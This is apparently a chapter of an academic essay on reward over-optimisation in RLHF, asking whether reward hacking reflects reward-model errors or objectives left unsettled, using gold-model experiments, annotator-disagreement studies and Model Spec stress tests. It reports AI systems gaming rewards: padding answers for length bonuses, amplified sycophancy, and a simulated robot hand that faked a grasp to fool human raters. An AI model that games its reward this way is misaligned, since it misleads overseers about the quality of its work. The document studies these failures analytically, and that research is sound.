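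*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and defends the view that no requirement of rationality is essentially about consistency over time. If that is right, the company doesn't have to keep to its first choice merely because it made that choice. It could still have good reasons to do so, for example if users have come to expect long answers.

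## How optimisation affects errors and unsettled cases

A company rarely stops training when its assistant starts to favour long answers. It keeps using the same reward model, and the answers often get worse. How they get worse might show whether the reward model was wrong or the objective was never settled, but only if further training affects errors and unsettled cases differently.

### How a search finds errors

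Suppose a language model writes ten equally good answers, and the reward model scores each with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the company keeps the answer with the highest score, the reward model will have overrated that answer by about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the figure rises to about 3.2. The reward model is just as accurate as before, but the highest of 1,000 errors tends to be larger than the highest of ten.

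In practice, answers differ in quality. If quality varies as much as the errors do, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 points above the average, and half of that lead comes from better quality and half from error. Random errors therefore make the top answer look better than it is, but it is still better than a typical answer.

Errors that depend on the answer can do more damage than random ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the answer, and random noise. Hacking occurs when training keeps raising the average bias. For example, a reward model might give a small undeserved bonus for each extra paragraph. The bonus hardly affects the ranking of answers of ordinary length, but training can lengthen answers until the total bonus outweighs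 the loss of clarity.

### How a divided verdict becomes a rule

Optimisation can also turn a slight preference into near-uniform behaviour. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from the reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's reward.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power 20, which is about 3,300. A model that wrote A and B equally often before training now writes B about once in 3,300 answers.

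The table gives the probability of A for other splits and penalties, again assuming that the reference model writes both answers equally often.

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The policy reproduces the annotators' split only at β = 1.

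The outcome also depends on the reference model. If it wrote B 3,300 times as often as A, training at β = 0.05 would leave the two about equally common. In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer zero probability, and no amount of reward can make the trained model produce it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse.

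Keeping the best of several answers can be even less sensitive to the size of the majority. Suppose half the candidates are of type A, and the reward model scores every A slightly above every B. The best of ten will be an A unless all ten are Bs, which happens one time in 1,024. These odds are the same whether the gap in reward is 0.41 or 0.0041.

The same arithmetic applies to clear errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to a model that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. If the reward slightly favours agreement, training makes agreement more common. The effect is larger when the original model often agrees and often corrects the user, and small when it almost never agrees.

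Uniform behaviour after training doesn't show whether the objective was definite. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random error. If the company wants A, and the 40% of votes that went to B are mistakes, then exaggerating the majority helps by filtering them out. But if nothing settled the choice between A and B, the same calculation produces a consistent policy that nobody chose.

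### The gold-model experiments

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

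Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best of n answers: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a / (2b), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

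Optimising against a larger proxy, or one trained on more data, led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

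They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better in those data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy's errors were instead independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly.

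Like other experiments that fix the true reward in advance, these can't test whether real objectives are definite. The gold model scores every answer, so one of any two answers is better unless their scores are equal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between labels and what people intend.

The design could even make an unsettled case look like an error. Suppose the gold model gives higher scores to short answers and the proxy to long ones, while the objective leaves length open. As training lengthens the answers, the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, just as they would if the proxy were wrong. The falling gold score shows that the two models rate the optimised answers differently, but not that the objective favours shorter ones.

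### Later versions of the experiment

Most later studies have kept a single gold standard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same set-up to show that combining several proxies reduces overoptimisation. It explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. This explanation treats human preferences as complex but complete.

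*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The paper likens reward optimisation to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, which is close to the example of the ten answers.

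A definite gold standard is harder to assume in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model on Reddit votes for stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Some reasoned in writing before choosing a story, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on stories by people. But when the judges supplied the reward for training new writing models, those trained by the judges that answered at once reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One model trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, and then fell to 501.

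Raychev and colleagues stress that these results depend on their gold model. In two settings, they asked another language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the stories from training with the quick judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to confirm or reject the gold model's ranking. The highly rated stories also had an obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of those from the quick judge's best writer began with the same line.

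*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a gold judge from a different model family and treats a rising proxy curve with a falling gold curve as the sign of hacking. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. This is true if the bias raises every score by the same amount, but a fixed bias toward short answers lowers a judge's scores more as answers get longer, so it can make the gold curve fall even when the proxy makes no error.

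### A test with several standards

A better test would track several measures of quality, each based on an admissible reading of the objective. If training exploits a clear error, all the measures should fall as the reward rises. If training is deciding an unsettled case, some should rise and others fall. This test is an inference from the definitions of clear errors and unsettled cases, not an established method.

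In the earlier example of three answers about vaccines, training might move the assistant from the short, clear answer A to the long, clear B, and then to the padded C. The table shows how much each score has changed since the start.

| | When the assistant gives B | When the assistant gives C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +2 | +3 |
| Admissible function 1 | −3 | −7 |
| Admissible function 2 | +3 | −3 |
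| Admissible function 3 | −1 | −5 |

The admissible scores first spread apart and then all fall below their starting points. A reader who looked only at the final column would miss that training first resolved an open question about length. One who followed only the first function would see a steady decline and might blame the reward model for all of it. Averaging over many prompts could also hide the pattern, because training may introduce errors into some answers while resolving open questions in others.

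For questions with checkable answers, a single measure may be enough. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a legal-reasoning model's answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and the proxy reward rose. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. That change is unlikely to be an improvement on any admissible measure of legal reasoning.

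For open-ended aims, the main difficulty is that the measures may be wrong. Their scores can diverge even when the objective is settled, as those of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did during reinforcement learning. The measures can also give similar scores and all be wrong. In the same experiments, every reward model in one group gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

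More data and larger models should shrink a spread caused by errors in the measures, but not one caused by an unsettled objective. Even if the spread persists, the designers could have settled the objective without telling the people who built the measures.

A measure can also miss the damage altogether. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) tracked an image generator with ImageReward, a score that was not used in training. The score rose from 0.84 to about 1.2 while the variety among images for the same prompt fell by almost half. ImageReward rates one image at a time, so it can't detect a loss of variety. The paper therefore does not use such scores to measure reward hacking.

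### The nearest experiments

*MEND* (2026) comes close to the test, though it was written to introduce a training method for image generators. The researchers trained a generator on one automatic score at a time and tracked several others. When they trained it on a score for aesthetic appeal, that score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 over 200 updates. Measures of human preference fell, though one of them, HPSv3, rose at first and ended only slightly below its starting point. A measure of how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.239 to 0.099. A generator whose images don't match their prompts is failing by almost any standard, so this looks like a clear error.

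When the generator was trained on PickScore, which is based on people's choices between images, the other scores instead rose early and then mostly levelled off. This suggests real improvement, although variety again fell by more than half. In a run trained on another preference score, HPSv2.1, that score kept rising while HPSv3 began to fall. This could mean that HPSv2.1 was wrong, or that the two scores reflect different reasonable tastes. The curves don't show which explanation is right, because nobody had established that both scores were admissible measures of what the generator was meant to do.

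In the closest experiment with language models, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model to answer medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A second model supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

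During training with a weak checker, the checker's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the checker had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. This is good evidence that the checker was making mistakes. But the panel members were applying one rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that people with different admissible standards would also agree.

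With a strong checker, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't use them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, relevant and accurate. Whether to trade concision for completeness is an open choice, like the vaccine company's choice about length. But it is hard to think of an admissible standard for medical answers that would accept less accuracy in exchange for completeness. The two groups of judges therefore probably disagreed partly because the rubrics left out something that mattered.

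None of these experiments started with several standards that the objective's designers accepted as fair readings of it. A company could run one in which its designers approved three descriptions of a good explanation, perhaps one favouring brevity, one favouring fullness and one balancing the two. Separate groups of raters could then each apply one description to answers saved throughout training. If all three ratings fell, the reward model would be at fault. If the rating for fullness rose while the rating for brevity fell, and the designers still accepted all three descriptions after reading the answers, training would have settled a question they had left open.

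## Whether annotators and written rules agree on the objective

Until a company runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from several people or models judging the same answers. These judges often disagree. If they all applied the same standard, they would mostly agree, and the exceptions would look like mistakes. But the disagreement could have several causes, so it does not yet show that the objective is unsettled.

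Suppose two designers at the vaccine company, Ana and Ben, have written a guideline for annotators. An objective can be unsettled within a person, as when Ana picks the short explanation on Monday and the long one on Friday, and nothing about her makes either choice the right one. It can also be unsettled between people. If Ana always wants short explanations, Ben always wants long ones, and the company has never decided whose view counts, then the company has no definite objective, even though Ana and Ben each have one. Finally, an objective can be unsettled in a text. The wording in the guideline, "complete but concise", fits both short and long explanations, even if Ana and Ben were both thinking of short ones when they wrote it.

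A dataset with one judgement per pair is not enough to distinguish these situations. Ana has to judge the same pair more than once before anyone can see that she wavers, and disagreement among readers of the guideline does not show what its writers meant.

### Where annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that keep every annotator's judgement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked their preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.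 Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it saw less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One is an underspecified task, which played a part in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Four concern style, namely verbosity (the most common cause in both samples), format, complexity and aesthetic taste. Another four concern refusals, such as whether to refuse at all and which of two refusals is better. The last is errors in the answers, which played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The shares overlap because a pair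 can have several causes. One underspecified prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited, which are both reasonable ways to follow the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators for their reasons in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Its classification of these reasons agreed poorly with linguists' earlier analysis of why people differed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

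Even a real difference in taste among annotators may not change the company's objective. Zhang and colleagues point out that some developers adopt a fixed policy for divisive requests, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse. Under that policy, the model should refuse whenever annotators are split over whether it should.

### A tie and a split

Standard reward models score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagree over which is better as when they agree. A small gap between the scores therefore does not identify the pairs that annotators disagree on, and when Zhang and colleagues tried to find those pairs this way, they did slightly worse than guessing. A single score for each answer cannot distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one that divides people.

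They therefore trained reward models that give each answer an average score and a spread. The difference between two answers then has a spread too. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each verdict matches the annotators' verdicts. If two answers have the same average score, the predictions depend on the spread:

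| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Most annotators in the first row see no difference, while almost half of those in the second have strong but opposing preferences. A standard reward model would assign both pairs a reward gap of zero.

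The new models found diverging pairs better than chance, though not by much. Given one diverging pair and one other pair, the best of them would rank the diverging one as more divisive about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref model was also as accurate as a standard one at predicting which answer annotators preferred. However, the spread does not show why annotators disagree. An answer with a mistake that only half the annotators notice could have the same spread as one with a format that only half of them like.

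### Labels that their own authors withdraw

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated mistakes from legitimate variation by asking annotators to judge their own work. The annotators read a premise and decided whether it made a second sentence true, made it false, or did neither. Four people labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 one-sentence reasons, one for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, without names, and marked whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

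In one example, the premise was that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second sentence as true and another marked it as false. The other two chose "neither" because the premise gives a lowest price but no highest one. In the second round, the first two rejected their own reasons and the other two kept theirs, so "neither" was the only label left.

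Annotators upheld 89% of their own reasons. Once the researchers removed the mistakes that annotators had withdrawn, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. So mistakes caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so an ordinary sample would show less disagreement.

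They also tried a stricter rule, which kept a reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. Alpha then reached 0.69. But this rule lets a majority overrule an annotator who still stands by her reading, so using it means assuming the majority's standard is right.

The second round may have changed people's standards as well as exposing their mistakes, since everyone read everyone else's reasons. Something similar may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where annotators scored how subjective texts were. Their first scores correlated only weakly with one another's. When two of them rescored 250 texts, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. They had moved towards a common standard that differed from the ones they had started with.

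### Annotators who contradict themselves

People also change their minds about which AI answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, including 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

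Mistakes and missing preferences can produce the same rate of repeated choices, so we can't infer that a third of these preferences never existed. If people have a definite favourite in every pair but pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, they will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they instead have a firm preference in only 36% of pairs, never make mistakes on those, and choose at random on the rest, they will also repeat their choice in 68% of cases (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). The table shows how often each group would make the same choice in every session, excluding ties.

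| Number of sessions | Always a favourite, with 20% slips | Firm in 36% of pairs, coin tosses in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

A third session would not help, because with two options the rate for two sessions determines the rate for three. Ten sessions would separate the groups clearly, but by then most people would remember their answers or have lost interest.

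Examples of annotators contradicting themselves can be more informative than how often they do so. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one while answering. The paper reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, in which the same person rated identical answers at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there!" in reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54.

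Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as ratings with no real preference behind them. They classed another 14, including the reply about Kanye, as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which comes to mind. The Kanye reply is the most plausible example here of an objective unsettled within one person, because both standards are reasonable and the annotator may never have chosen between them. But the researchers inferred the causes from the content, and because they looked only at people who had contradicted themselves, the 44 cases cannot show how common such cases are.

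An annotator can also rate something inconsistently even though the company has settled it. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Any company that wants a safe assistant would reject the 0, whatever the annotator's reason for it.

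These contradictions can affect what a reward model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. But some of the effect may be arithmetical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

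Asking annotators to explain their choices may not settle such cases, because people can justify choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice. Four times each, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They failed to notice in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with Venus, but then praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

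Some participants probably had a preference but had forgotten the wording, since the page did not show the two answers side by side. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had originally chosen. But the experiment suggests that people will defend a choice merely because someone tells them they made it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding who had written each reason.

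Designers may be no more stable than annotators. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert repeated the exercise twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed in much the same places, but many of the labels changed. Agreement between runs was 0.47 to 0.73 for boundaries and 0.17 to 0.29 for labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes. This is only one reader, but it illustrates how someone can be consistent on one part of a task and not another, and can define a category without always applying it the same way.

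### Firm preferences that do not add up

If annotators disagree with one another but each gives stable answers, each probably has a definite standard of their own. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found this pattern when people rated how similar two AI answers were. Annotators agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with an alpha of 0.37, but each was highly consistent when the same pair came back later in reverse order. The three-day test suggests that preferences between answers are less stable than these similarity ratings.

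In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they picked only one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation was therefore between people who each seemed to have a clear view. Annotators might still answer differently if asked again, so this is weaker evidence than repeated judgements would be.

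Annotators can also be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. If the company meant "informative", the other two annotators have misunderstood the task, and better instructions would correct them without changing the objective. If the company never chose among the three meanings, the same disagreement suggests that the objective itself is unsettled.

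People with definite preferences may not even have a common ranking for a reward model to learn. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes three people, each consistent, whose average preferences run in a circle. This would happen at the vaccine company if Ana and Ben asked a colleague, Chloe, for her opinion and they ranked three explanations as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
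|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Long | Illustrated |
| Ben | Long | Illustrated | Short |
| Chloe | Illustrated | Short | Long |

Two of the three annotators prefer the short explanation to the long one, two prefer the long one to the illustrated one, and two prefer the illustrated one to the short one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when all three explanations have the same score, which implies that each comparison is evenly balanced, even though no annotator is indifferent and every comparison has a two-thirds majority. Until the company decides how to combine the annotators' rankings, or whose to follow, the group has no ranking that the reward model could get wrong.

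Using a single AI model as the annotator does not guarantee a consistent ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles appeared in every model and dataset tested, more often than any single ranking with random noise could explain.

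### How much a list of principles settles

Companies write principles partly to stop annotators from each applying their own standard. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often a list of principles is enough to decide which of two answers is better. They asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or whether neither did. There is consensus if at least one principle supports an answer and none supports the other. There is conflict if different principles support different answers. For example, advice to take an aspirin may be more helpful than advice to see a doctor, but it does worse on a principle about referring people to experts. There is indifference if no principle supports either answer.

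In two safety datasets, the written rules conflicted on 15–20% of answer pairs, and on the rest they either agreed or favored neither answer. Where the rules agreed, human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and these judgements went against the consensus of the rules 20% and 14% of the time, respectively. Two reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF went against the consensus in about 22% of pairs, so the models had learned much of the human pattern.

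Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators did not work from the 21 principles, and Anthropic largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A choice that goes against the list may follow a good principle that is missing from it. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's opinions. GPT-4o went against it in fewer than 1% of pairs, as one would expect, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of pairs in HH-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can require judgement.

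Adding principles to the list turns some cases of indifference into consensus but also creates new conflicts, so the 15–20% figure applies only to these 21 principles. Another list could leave more or fewer cases open. Some conflicts may also be settled already, if the company has decided how much weight each principle carries.

When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, annotators tended to follow those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave less priority to being helpful. But they did not follow any principle every time, so their choices do not reveal fixed weights. Perhaps the right priority depends on the case, or different annotators had different priorities, or individual annotators had none. Repeated judgements from the same people would help to distinguish these explanations.

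### Models that read the same rules differently

A longer document could settle more cases than a list. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested one of the most detailed such documents, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

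They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judge whether responses from the five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with the Model Spec. By majority vote, all five responses failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. This is surprising, because five very different responses should be more likely to include one that complies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues infer that the failures often come from flaws in the spec. For example, under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, both helping and refusing may break a rule.

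The inference is reasonable for contradictions like this one, but five models could also make five different mistakes on a difficult request even when the rules are clear. The researchers also designed the requests to create conflicts, so we can't infer from the 9.7% how often ordinary requests expose a fault.

The judges often disagreed about whether a response complied. Across 5,000 responses, each pair of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for all the judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in strictness explain only part of this. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of responses and o3 to 36%. The two disagreed on 32% of responses, but would have disagreed on only 13% if Claude had objected to everything o3 did, plus some others.

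In one scenario, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Of the models judging the response, o3 found nothing wrong because the curriculum contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read such cases as signs that the Model Spec is ambiguous. That is plausible here, since a requirement to be factual does not obviously cover omissions. But the judges could also disagree because of random variation or misreading.

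AI judges vary from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on the same benchmark, and even the most reliable gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared run-to-run variation with real differences in interpretation. Two models that applied the same principle favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, while one model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement occur even when the model stays the same. If the judges of the Model Spec were similarly unstable, much of their disagreement would be weak evidence about the text.

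Misreading is easiest to spot when the text already covers the case. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave models a long definition of harassment with explicit exceptions. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano often failed to apply the exceptions. In 93% of its disagreements with the larger Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the content, for example because it had treated a fictional character as a real victim. The definition already covered these cases, so rewriting it would not fill a gap. The largest models also disagreed with one another, but more often over cases such as a slur in an educational discussion, where a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for education. Those disagreements look more like the result of faults in the definition.

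*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies with language models. In the seven studies where people agreed with one another most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 among people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and those same models. Disagreement between a model and people therefore doesn't always mean the model is wrong, although people and models may also have trouble with the same difficult texts.

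The same model can even apply one rule in two ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec and 500 conversations. Each judge applied every rule once in isolation and once as part of the full set. Verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the judge was nearly always more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all the rules.

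Such a change is not necessarily a mistake. As Liao and colleagues point out, courts read a law as a whole, and one provision can properly affect the meaning of another. But the judges might also be overlooking rules in a long list. Retraining a judge and rewriting the rules each made verdicts more consistent, which suggests that the judges and the rules both contributed to the inconsistency. Liao and colleagues also cite He and co-authors, who found that some ambiguity is inherent in rules written in ordinary language.

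*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) counts a rule as ambiguous to the extent that different people would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. This is practical to measure and could avoid the problem of assigning blame, but a clear rule would count as ambiguous if enough people read it carelessly. The measure also doesn't show what the rule's writers wanted. OpenAI's staff, for example, may have had a firm view about incomplete science curricula and failed to write it down, in which case the objective was settled even though the text was ambiguous.

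### When everyone agrees

Agreement can also be misleading. The designers and annotators who believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon all agreed, but they were wrong, and models can share a mistake too. In one of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all the OpenAI models refused. But the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits and includes a similar example, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. If the researchers have read the Model Spec correctly, all the models broke the same rule.

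A small group of annotators may also all agree by chance. If 20% of people would prefer the long explanation, four annotators chosen at random will all prefer the short one 41% of the time. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* included, as a quality check, 12 items on which earlier annotators had all agreed. The new annotators disagreed about these as well.

People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations* found this in about 13% of its items. For example, Ana might reject an explanation of vaccines because it is long, and Ben might reject it because it gets a date wrong. If someone corrects the date, Ana and Ben will disagree.

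## Which explanation fits known cases of reward hacking

Most accounts of reward hacking describe what a system did and why somebody disliked it. To tell whether it was a clear error, we also need to know what the reward scored, what the designers said before training, and whether people who know the facts agree that the behaviour was wrong. The designers' earlier statements are especially valuable because a company that dislikes a result can easily say afterwards that it never wanted it. The source of the reward also matters, because a learned reward depends on the judgements of annotators or users, who may not want what the designers want.

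### A hand that only seemed to hold the ball

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

The researchers wanted a grasp, and anyone watching from the side would have seen that this wasn't one, so it was clearly an error. Yet the reward model may have predicted the annotators' choices very well. An annotator who didn't know the grasp was fake would probably prefer it to a real attempt that narrowly missed, and the reward model would learn to score the fake higher.

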